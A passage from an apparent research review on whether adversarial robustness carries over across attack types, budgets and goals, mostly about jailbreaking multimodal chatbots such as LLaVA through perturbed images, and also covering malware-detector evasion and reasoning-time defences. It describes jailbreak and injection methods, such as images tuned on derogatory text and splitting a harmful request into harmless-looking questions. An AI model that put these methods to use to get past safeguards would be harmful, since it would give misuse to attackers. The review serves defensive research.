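Some apparent transfer also came from a weak test. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network trained on pixel shifts also seemed to resist concentrated changes when tested with gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and the allowed shifts are too small to raise them past the threshold. A larger change to a few pixels can do so, but gradient-based attacks miss it because the gradient is zero below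 the threshold. A network trained on several kinds of change at once still resisted attacks on only about half of the images when gradient-free methods were included.

### Unforeseen attacks and larger budgets

Kang, Sun and colleagues, who also ran the 2019 study of transfer between perturbation types, reasoned in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that real attackers change their methods, so a test should include attacks the model never met in training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes four attacks they devised for it. The defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which showed that a good score on the usual test, with bounded pixel shifts, was no substitute for testing other changes. That result describes ImageNet classifiers from 2019, and later training methods may do better.

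Protection can weaken even when the kind of change stays the same and only the budget grows. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 classifier at each of five budgets and tested every classifier at every budget. Three of the five show the pattern:

| Budget in training | Accuracy without attack | Under attack at 2/255 | Under attack at 8/255 |
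|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu take these results as evidence that robustness generalises poorly across budgets. That is fair for larger budgets, where the classifier trained at 2/255 loses almost two thirds of its accuracy. A classifier tested at a smaller budget than it was trained on loses little accuracy, because every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. Training at 8/255 gives 75.8% at 2/255, only 3.5 points below the classifier trained for that budget. Specificity is therefore a problem here only when an attack exceeds the training budget, which a malicious user can do because no limit applies to how much they change the image they upload.

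### Malware detectors trained on one attack and tested on another

In malware detection, attacks with the same goal can change the input in very different ways. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image as malicious or benign. Both of their attacks aim to make malware pass as benign. One uses the detector's weights to shift every value in the image slightly, without having to produce a program that runs. The other, MalGuise, uses only the detector's score and alters the program file in ways that keep it working, which changes scattered parts of the image.

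Li and colleagues trained versions of the detector on each attack and tested every version on both attacks. The success rates below are averages over five monthly updates and three detection thresholds. The rows for small shifts show the variant that resisted such shifts best.

| What the detector trained on | Success of small shifts (8/255) | Success of file changes | Malware caught without an attack |
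|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small shifts, up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Small shifts, up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| File changes to recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| File changes to older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training worked against the attack it used. Training on file changes had no measurable effect on small shifts, which still succeeded every time, even at 2/255. Training on small shifts had no consistent effect on file changes, which succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time across the six detectors trained that way, compared with 12.9% with no defence. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every version of the detector catches, so the baseline is zero and $T$ ranges from about $-0.16$ to 0.21. These differences are smaller than the month-to-month variation.

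File changes rarely succeeded against the undefended detector, so a defence had little harm to remove. Li and colleagues think the detector's architecture already dampens scattered changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, where a test could have shown transfer more easily. An attack that succeeds every time may also hide a small benefit that would appear at a lower budget. The attackers also differ in what they know, so the kind of change may not explain the whole failure.

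Li and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness depends on the threat it faces. Their results support this for two attacks with a common goal. A jailbreak also changes the goal, so a developer who trained on labels has even less reason to assume the model is protected against it.

### Fog, contrast and compression

A robust encoder can also be more fragile than an ordinary one when no attacker is involved. Malik and colleagues ran LLaVA with several encoders on images with 15 common corruptions, each at five severity levels, and measured how much the score fell from the mildest level to the most severe. They used a version of FARE trained at 4/255.

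| Corruption | Fall in captioning score, standard CLIP | Fall in captioning score, FARE | Fall in question-answering accuracy, standard CLIP | Fall in question-answering accuracy, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 8% | 21% |
| Contrast | 31% | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 7% | 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 19% | 24% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 10% | 2% |

In captioning, FARE's score fell further than standard CLIP's on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except JPEG compression and elastic distortion. The gaps for fog and contrast were much smaller in question answering, perhaps because a model can get many answers right without seeing the image clearly.

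One possible explanation is that training at 4/255 teaches an encoder to ignore differences of a few steps between pixel values. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between an object and its background, so some of the differences the encoder needs may become small enough for it to ignore. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, which a robust encoder may not have been using. FARE's training method isn't the whole cause, because an encoder adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions lost 61% of its captioning score in fog and 95% under the contrast corruption.

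These figures leave out any damage at the mildest level, because the comparison starts there. A poor caption is also a different failure from a harmful reply. Fog may even make a jailbreak harder, if the model can no longer recognize what the image contains. But the results do undermine the idea that FARE's embedding is stable in general. The bound on an attacker's gain uses $\Delta$, the largest movement of the embedding over a particular perturbation set, and a small $\Delta$ for pixel shifts of 4/255 evidently doesn't imply a small $\Delta$ for fog.

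### Training on more attacks

The obvious response is to train on more kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. For each training image they generated one attack of every kind, then trained either on all of them or only on the one that raised the loss most. The second method gave the CIFAR10 network 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between pixel shifts and concentrated changes. Separate networks, each facing only the attack it had trained on, reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so 66.2% is the most a single network could have achieved without a trade-off. Training on both kinds therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points, which is small compared with the gain over the network trained on pixel shifts alone, which scored 16.4%.

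This approach assumes that the developer can list the possible attacks in advance and set a budget for each, and that the attacker uses only one at a time. Tramèr and Boneh tested the second assumption by letting the attacker combine a partial rotation and translation with a partial pixel shift, scaled so that together they used up a single budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the networks had trained on both types of perturbation. Mixing pixel shifts with concentrated changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, which is consistent with their proof that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

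*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares another multi-attack method, MSD, with Tramèr and Boneh's networks. On CIFAR10, both training and testing used pixel shifts and concentrated changes at fixed budgets, so the comparison shows how well a model can cover a known list of perturbations, but not whether a longer list helps against one that is missing from it. The compute needed for Tramèr and Boneh's methods also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of perturbation. A longer list doesn't fix the two-coordinate example either, because the label loss there doesn't depend on $a_2$, however many ways the attacker has of changing $x_2$.

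Li and colleagues suggest training one detector on small shifts and another on file changes, then flagging a program if either detector does. An attacker would then have to fool both at once. They note that this could raise more false alarms and would take more resources to run. According to Tramèr and Boneh, two classifiers that each resist one kind of change may resist neither when combined. Flagging a program when either detector does is safer than averaging their outputs, but an attacker might still find a file that gets past both, and neither detector has trained on such files.

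In continual robust training (Dai et al., 2025), the developer keeps training the model as new attacks appear, so they don't need to know every attack at the start. This suits a field like malware detection, where developers retrain regularly anyway, but it assumes that they discover each attack and can generate enough examples to train on. The first person to use an attack still faces a model that wasn't trained on it. Generating examples can also be slow. In the malware study, a monthly update that trained on modified files from both older and recent malware took 18.4 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for an update with no defence. Nearly all of the extra time went into generating the modifications to the older malware.

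Hou and Liu address the budget problem with a single network that receives the attack budget as an extra input. A small added module turns the budget $\epsilon$ into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and an offset $B(\epsilon)$, which adjust the output $F(x)$ of the network's intermediate layers:

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. In training, they draw a budget at random, attack the image within that budget and give the network the same number. The module adds only 4.6% to the number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, when the network receives the correct budget, it reaches 93.9% accuracy without an attack, 80.5% at 2/255 and 45.2% at 8/255. The last two figures are slightly better than those of the classifiers trained for those budgets.

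The gains depend on the dataset and the network. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a classifier trained for that budget. Entering a budget that is far too low also hurts accuracy, which fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 when the budget was set to zero during an attack at 8/255. A cautious developer can always enter 8/255, and accuracy without an attack is then 87.4%, higher than the 84.1% from ordinary adversarial training at that budget.

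Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown budget to future work. Their main image tests use pixel shifts of up to 8/255. They also test the method on a news classifier, against an attack that substitutes words, each limited in how far it can differ from the original. In both settings the attacker alters an existing input within a set limit. When a chatbot's user uploads a scrambled image, or one made from scratch, there is no original to measure the change from and no correct budget to enter.

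## The case that misuse is not a problem of small perturbations

Some researchers think robustness to small changes has little to do with misuse, because a jailbreaker can write a prompt from scratch instead of altering an existing one. They think preventing misuse depends on whether a chatbot can work out what the user is asking for.

### Realistic rules for attackers

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case under each of their rules for attackers.

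| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person could notice | None they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
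| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Jailbreakers, like spammers, belong near the bottom of this table.

Attackers also tend to pick the easiest method that works. Papers on small perturbations often warned that someone might slightly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Likewise, someone who can get a harmful answer by rewording a question has no reason to make small changes to an image's pixels.

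Gilmer and colleagues also tested a strong defence against changes beyond the limit used in its training. The defence was a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry's team had trained to withstand pixel shifts of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the classifier's internals, drew a line across the image at a random angle and caused an error after a median of six tries. Training with a higher limit would not have solved the background problem, because any limit high enough to cover those changes would also have covered pictures of other digits.

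Robust training may even help an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. In Hou and Liu's tests, training at 8/255 roughly tripled the error rate on such images, which would raise this attacker's chance of success. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument in their paper. He thinks the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

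### Why language models make the problem harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an expanded version of their paper on adversarial problems, that language models make these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The first difficulty in defining them is deciding how much an attacker may change the input. An image classifier's correct output depends on its input, so researchers require an altered image to stay close to the original. Otherwise, an attacker could just replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. But a language model should never produce certain harmful text, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on the changes to allow. Attackers can also retrain an open language model, whereas this attack would be pointless against a classifier because anyone could retrain it to be wrong.

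Adversarial training, the defence that worked best for images, is also harder to apply to misuse. It needs a search that finds nearly the worst allowed input, and gradients make that search effective for pixels. The search is harder for misuse because text consists of separate tokens and harm has no agreed formula, and human attackers still found worse inputs than automated searches did. Developers therefore train mostly against attacks they already know. Evaluation is also a problem because researchers usually use another language model to judge harm. Rando and colleagues note that a defence could use the same judge to block replies, and would then be rated perfectly safe by definition.

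Rando and colleagues point out that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They are answering the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier must recognize guacamole and also never label a cat as guacamole.

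### Invariance and sensitivity

A model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded, but it should stop refusing if an edit removes the harmful intent. For example, if a school's homework assistant may comment on pupils' essays but must not write them, it should refuse any rewording of "write my essay" but help when the request changes to "comment on my essay".

| Request | Word edits from the first request | Correct response |
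|---|---|---|
| Write my essay on volcanoes | 0 | Refuse |
| Check my essay on volcanoes | 1 | Help |
| I need 500 words about volcanoes to hand in tomorrow | 9 | Refuse |

A developer might train the assistant to treat every request within a fixed number of edits of the first request the same way. A budget of 9 edits catches the reworded request but also makes the assistant refuse to check an essay. A budget of 1 edit also causes that refusal, and it misses the reworded request. The opposite mistake, helping when the assistant should refuse, matters more for misuse. If the assistant learns to help with the second request and everything one word away from it, it will write the essay.

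Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made this precise. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people would give an input and $f(x)$ the model's label. A sensitivity error occurs when a change alters $f$ but not $\mathcal{O}$, and an invariance error when it alters $\mathcal{O}$ but not $f$. The smallest change that alters the true label is

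$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\},$$

leaving aside inputs that people can't label at all. For the first essay request, $\varepsilon^*$ is one word. Training with a budget below $\varepsilon^*$ leaves the model free to err on more distant inputs that keep their label. Once the budget reaches $\varepsilon^*$, training pushes the model to give the wrong answer on the nearest input whose label has changed.

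A distance measure would avoid the dilemma if it always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. For misuse, a measure that grouped requests perfectly by intent would already be a perfect detector of harmful requests. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to a request and a disguised version of it, also needs someone to decide which requests share an intent.

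The experiments used handwritten digits, the only image task on which researchers could train strongly robust models at the time. One classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel could change by up to 0.4. A team member edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy by the original label, even when the edit had turned the digit into another one.

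A change of 0.4 is 102/255, more than 25 times the budget of 4/255 used for FARE and TeCoA. Tramèr and colleagues found some excess invariance even in models trained at budgets below 0.1, but a shift of 4/255 will seldom change what a person sees in a photograph. The trade-off is therefore a fairly weak objection to robust image encoders, but a much stronger one to defending text the same way, because one word can reverse a request's meaning.

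### One defence against several goals

If judging meaning is the hard part, more time to think might help, whatever the size of the change to the input. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer before answering and did no adversarial training for the tasks. The attackers' goals varied, and some tasks had a clear right answer while others were judged under a policy that people could dispute.

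| Attacker's goal | Clear right answer? | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer a maths problem with 42, or with the correct answer plus 1 or times 7 | Yes | Attack success tended to zero |
| Make a browsing model print a word chosen by the attacker | Yes | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Make the model break an unambiguous rule | Yes | Attack success fell |
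| Get harmful information with 35 known jailbreaks | Often disputed | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Get harmful information by rewriting the request up to 25 times | Often disputed | Little or no improvement |

The attacker in the last row was a program built on a language model that learned from its failed attempts. Zaremba and colleagues let it word its prompts just as freely in the test with unambiguous rules, where longer reasoning helped, so this freedom alone can't explain why longer reasoning didn't help with harmful requests. They attribute the difference to the policy and the grader. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the model then gave general information that its policy might allow. The grader compared this reply with the original harmful request and counted the attack as successful.

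This explanation supports the third view in part, because longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule but can't determine what the rule should be. The flat result is also poor evidence that the model failed, because some of the attacks counted as successes may not have broken any policy. Longer reasoning did help against misuse in a test with 40 human attackers and expert judges. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a violation at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the number was almost the same at the three middle levels. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

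Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions planted in its input to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused near 70% throughout. No attacker rewrote these requests, so a mismatch created by rewriting can't explain the lack of improvement. The researchers suggest that ambiguity about what counts as harmful may still be the reason.

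Wu and colleagues' main challenge concerns models whose reasoning users can read. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains harmful text is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When they scored the reasoning itself, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit on reasoning length rose. A misuse attacker can take instructions from the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal, whereas an attacker who planted an instruction to change the final answer gains little from seeing the model discuss it in its reasoning. Longer reasoning can therefore protect against one goal and make another easier to reach.

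### Whether the reply is usable

A model may still produce useless text after a jailbreak gets past its refusal. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noted that papers often reported jailbreak success rates near 100%, and found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgments. Using their benchmark, StrongREJECT, which scores how much specific, useful information a reply gives, they found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

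Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on questions it doesn't refuse. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of maths problems correctly and a jailbreak imposes a tax of 92%, the highest they found. The jailbroken model would then get only 7.2% right, even if it never refused.

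Odd wording could also cause a low score. One test used maths problems rewritten to be about bombs and other dangerous things, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse. The test included only problems the model solved when they were rewritten around unicorns and similar harmless oddities, so strange wording alone was unlikely to explain the errors. Some jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, had almost no jailbreak tax, which shows that training a model to refuse had not destroyed the underlying ability.

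The tax has since shrunk for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks and kept the best result from ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack tested reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

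The choice of measure affects $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that a defence removes. Suppose a defence forces attackers to switch from a jailbreak with no tax to one with a 33% tax, and that neither is ever refused. If the baseline is zero, $T$ is 0 when researchers count non-refusals and 0.33 when they count correct answers. With a 7.7% tax, $T$ measured by correct answers is only about 0.08. Forcing attackers to use clumsier methods therefore protects a weak model much more than a strong one.

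### Where small perturbations still matter

People who expect robustness to transfer can accept most of this argument for text and still argue for robust image encoders. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use gradients to optimize an image far more easily than text. TeCoA's result in the LLaVA jailbreak test suggests that training on small perturbations can partly block such image attacks.

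A model may also need a robust encoder before it can judge meaning at all. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that longer reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. They cite the OpenAI study, in which longer reasoning reduced the success of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. They also asked chatbots to name the object in the same 200 attacked images, with and without written reasoning.

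| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA, with more extensive adversarial training | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gain was statistically significant only for the two robust models, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is small for 200 images. A stronger attack gave clearer results. McDonald and colleagues tuned images to make the chatbots misdescribe an object, while the prompt gave the correct description and told them to trust it over the image. At a budget of 64/255, repeating the description five times raised the attack's average number of steps from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. With FARE, the average rose from 7 to 9 at that budget and from 19 to 27 at 16/255. The attackers wanted wrong labels or chosen words, so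 these results don't show that the same combination would stop harmful advice.

Rando and colleagues also consider precisely defined problems, such as bounded pixel changes, useful because researchers can measure progress on them. They doubt that anyone who can't solve those will solve the vaguer problems of language models. How much security a robust encoder adds depends on what else the attacker can do. A malicious user can attack with text instead, and a third party who controls only an image on a web page can still put readable instructions in it, which robustness to bounded pixel changes would not stop.

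## Image attacks: when the attacker's goal and budget change

Robust vision encoders allow a direct test of transfer because their developers trained them without any harmful text, and researchers then attacked them to make a chatbot produce harmful text. All the results below come from versions of LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 chatbot far weaker than current models, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. We can still compare how the same encoders hold up when the attacker's goal or budget changes.

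### Making the chatbot print a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and colleagues tested a third-party attack by trying to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, including a false medical claim, bad financial advice and a web link. They tried each sentence on 25 photographs, with 10,000 search steps per attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the exact sentence appeared in the reply.

| Encoder | Training budget | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
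|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

This is clear evidence that robustness transfers between attacker goals. TeCoA was trained to preserve ImageNet labels and FARE to keep its embedding stable, yet both stopped an attacker who wanted the model to output particular words. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, still a large drop from 100%.

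Attackers who only wanted a bad caption did much better. At 4/255, they cut LLaVA's captioning score from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE and from 88.3 to 35.3 with TeCoA, both trained at that budget. A single exact sentence is a much narrower target than any wrong description, so a 0% success rate at forcing that sentence doesn't mean the attack left the embedding unchanged.

The protection also weakens as the budget grows. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested FARE against larger changes than the 4/255 it was trained at.

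| Test of FARE | Attempts per budget | Search steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Visual Defense* | 60 | 5,000 | 0% | 1.7% | 65% |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | 75 | 10,000 | 0% | 12% | Not tested |

Malik and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of attack on FARE at 8/255 as largely successful. They had retrained FARE for 336 by 336 pixel images instead of 224 by 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change and may explain part of the difference. Results at 8/255 range from almost complete protection to very little, even among encoders that are all called FARE and trained by the same method. At 16/255, four times the training budget, attacks on FARE succeed more often than they fail.

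Other encoders withstood attacks at 16/255 for longer. To build the chatbot Delta2-LLaVA, Wang's team adversarially trained an encoder from scratch on a web-scale collection of captioned images, then trained the chatbot itself on attacked images. McDonald and colleagues later combined Delta2-LLaVA with longer reasoning.

| Chatbot | Chosen-sentence success at 16/255 | Caption score during the attack at 8/255 |
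|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.0% | 57.9 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 26.7% | 54.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA, chatbot trained at 4/255 | 20.0% | 91.3 |
| Delta2-LLaVA, chatbot trained at 8/255 | 3.3% | 94.5 |

TeCoA beats FARE here, which is surprising because FARE's training targets the embedding directly. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to largely ignore the image. Such a model would be hard to attack through images, but also bad at describing them. They therefore report caption quality alongside the success rate, so that a model can't look safe just by being unhelpful. Delta2-LLaVA does well on both measures, so robustness doesn't require poor vision. But poor vision may explain some of TeCoA's protection, including its protection against jailbreaks.

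### Forty harmful prompts

To imitate a malicious user, Schlarmann and colleagues used the attack from Qi's team, which tunes one image on derogatory sentences. With full access to the model, they tuned a new image for each encoder at each budget and tested each image with 40 harmful prompts. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were both trained at 4/255. The last two columns give $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that the encoder removes.

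| Budget | Harmful replies, CLIP | Harmful replies, TeCoA | Harmful replies, FARE | $T$ for TeCoA | $T$ for FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 | – | – |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

For FARE, the calculations at the smallest and largest budgets are

$$T_{16}=1-\frac{15-13}{24-12}=0.83,\qquad T_{64}=1-\frac{23-13}{36-12}=0.58 .$$

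FARE removes about 83% of the attack-caused harm at four times its training budget and 58% at sixteen times. It removes none of the baseline harm, which makes up more than half of the total harm under FARE at 64/255.

TeCoA, whose encoder was trained only on ImageNet labels, did about as well as FARE against the jailbreaker at every budget. If robustness were specific to the training loss, we would expect TeCoA to do worse. The comparison is weak, though, because with 40 prompts only a large gap between the two encoders would stand out from chance, and TeCoA may have benefited from making LLaVA rely less on the image.

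The estimates of $T$ are also very rough. If we treat the four counts behind FARE's 0.58 as independent samples, the 95% range is about 0.2 to 0.95. The true range is probably narrower, because all four conditions used the same prompts. But the calculation doesn't account for the fact that each count under attack depends on a single image. If the search for that image went badly, all 40 results would make the defence look better, and adding more prompts wouldn't correct the error. Schlarmann's team call their evaluation preliminary and warn that it "might overestimate robustness", since jailbreak attacks are still improving.

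The 40 prompts fall into four categories, with a large difference between them that the totals don't show. This table shows the increase in harmful replies at 64/255 over each encoder's baseline.

| Category | Prompts | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 11 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Disinformation | 13 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Crime | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Existential risk | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

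The first category, identity attacks, is the closest to the derogatory sentences that the attacker tuned the image on, and the robust encoders prevented almost none of the extra harmful replies there. Nearly all of their benefit came from disinformation and crime. The image may still have produced the kind of harm it was tuned for, with the encoders mainly stopping the effect from spreading to other kinds. If so, an attacker who tuned an image on text about crime might get many more harmful replies about crime than these figures suggest. At 16/255, however, neither robust encoder allowed any extra harmful replies in the identity category, compared with six for CLIP. These numbers are very small, so the pattern needs to be tested in another experiment before it can be treated as a finding.

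### The same budget, two different results

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, FARE allowed only two extra harmful replies from 40 prompts, yet an attacker with the same budget could make LLaVA print a chosen sentence in 65% of attempts. Controlling a chatbot's exact words is probably not easier than controlling its willingness to answer.

Part of the explanation is probably how hard each attacker tried. In the sentence test, the attacker tuned a separate image for each attempt to make the chatbot produce one fixed sentence, and success meant producing that sentence. In the jailbreak test, one image had to work with 40 requests that it hadn't been tuned for. The sentence attacker also asked for a caption, which the chatbot has no reason to refuse, whereas the jailbreaker had to overcome the language model's safety training.

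A malicious user gains nothing by making a chatbot repeat text they already have. Dictating a sentence would help them if it were an opening that agrees to the request and the chatbot then filled in the rest. ImgJP, one of the three jailbreaks that Hossain and Imteaj chose for testing Sim-CLIP+, has roughly this objective. It raises the probability of replies that typically begin by agreeing to the request.

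An attacker who tuned an image for one harmful request at a time might therefore do considerably better against FARE at 16/255 than the 40-prompt test suggests. The 83% figure measures protection against one reusable image, and applying it to an attacker who wants a single answer and has time to search for it would be risky.

### About 1,200 toxic prompts

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, using the same attack with about 1,200 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text. An automated classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies above 0.5 counted as toxic. Their best model in this test combines a robust encoder with adversarial training of the chatbot. The last row of the table comes from their 2025 paper, where they ran the same test on a chatbot built around ViT-G, an adversarially trained encoder with a billion parameters.

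| Model | Toxic replies at 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| LLaVA with Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Best model in the 2026 test | 196 | 252 | 261 |
| Robust-LLaVA with ViT-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |

Neither paper gives a count for these prompts without an attack, so we can't calculate $T$, but we can check how much the missing baseline matters. It could be substantial, because the prompts invite toxic replies even with an ordinary image. If the baseline were zero for every model, FARE's $T$ would be 0.52 at 16/255, 0.41 at 64/255 and −0.16 at 128/255. If it were 150 for every model, the values would be 0.71, 0.58 and −0.22. For the best 2026 model, $T$ at 128/255 would be 0.52 with a baseline of zero and 0.72 with a baseline of 150. Under either assumption, FARE's protection disappears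 at the largest budget, while the best 2026 model keeps at least half of its protection.

At 128/255, LLaVA gives 85 more toxic replies with FARE than with the original CLIP encoder and no defence. It is safer to conclude that FARE gives no protection at this budget than that it makes LLaVA more vulnerable, because some of the gap may be luck in the attacker's search. An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the image from a smaller one, so a perfect search would never do worse as the budget grows. Yet the count for CLIP fell by 70 between 16/255 and 64/255, which is nearly as large as the gap between FARE and CLIP at 128/255. If we use the attacker's best image for CLIP at any budget, which produced 573 toxic replies, the gap to FARE's 626 shrinks to 53.

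A perturbation at that budget is hardly small, since a change of 128 out of 255 covers half the range of a pixel value. An attacker who starts from a photograph can blend in any other picture at half strength, and one who starts from a plain grey image can produce any picture. FARE had trained on changes one thirty-second of that size. The larger robust models had also trained on small changes, but their count stayed well below CLIP's. Their encoders had trained on far more varied images than FARE had.

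The counts also mix different kinds of toxicity. Most of the toxic replies were obscene, and very few contained threats. At 16/255 with CLIP, for example, 443 replies were obscene and 33 were threatening. A defence could therefore do well in this test by making the chatbot swear less, without doing much about dangerous instructions. At 64/255, switching LLaVA from CLIP to FARE reduced obscene replies from 387 to 237, but attacks on identity groups only from 72 to 59. This resembles the category pattern in the 40-prompt test. At 128/255, however, the same switch increased obscene replies from 410 to 513 and reduced identity attacks from 104 to 40, which is a reason not to read much into the resemblance.

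Sim-CLIP weakens at a smaller budget than FARE. Its count rises from 238 at 16/255, less than half of CLIP's, to 422 at 64/255, only 16% below CLIP's. The attacker used the same search method at both budgets, so the shared use of gradients that Hossain and Imteaj pointed to doesn't guarantee protection at larger budgets.

### Conflicting labels in the two papers

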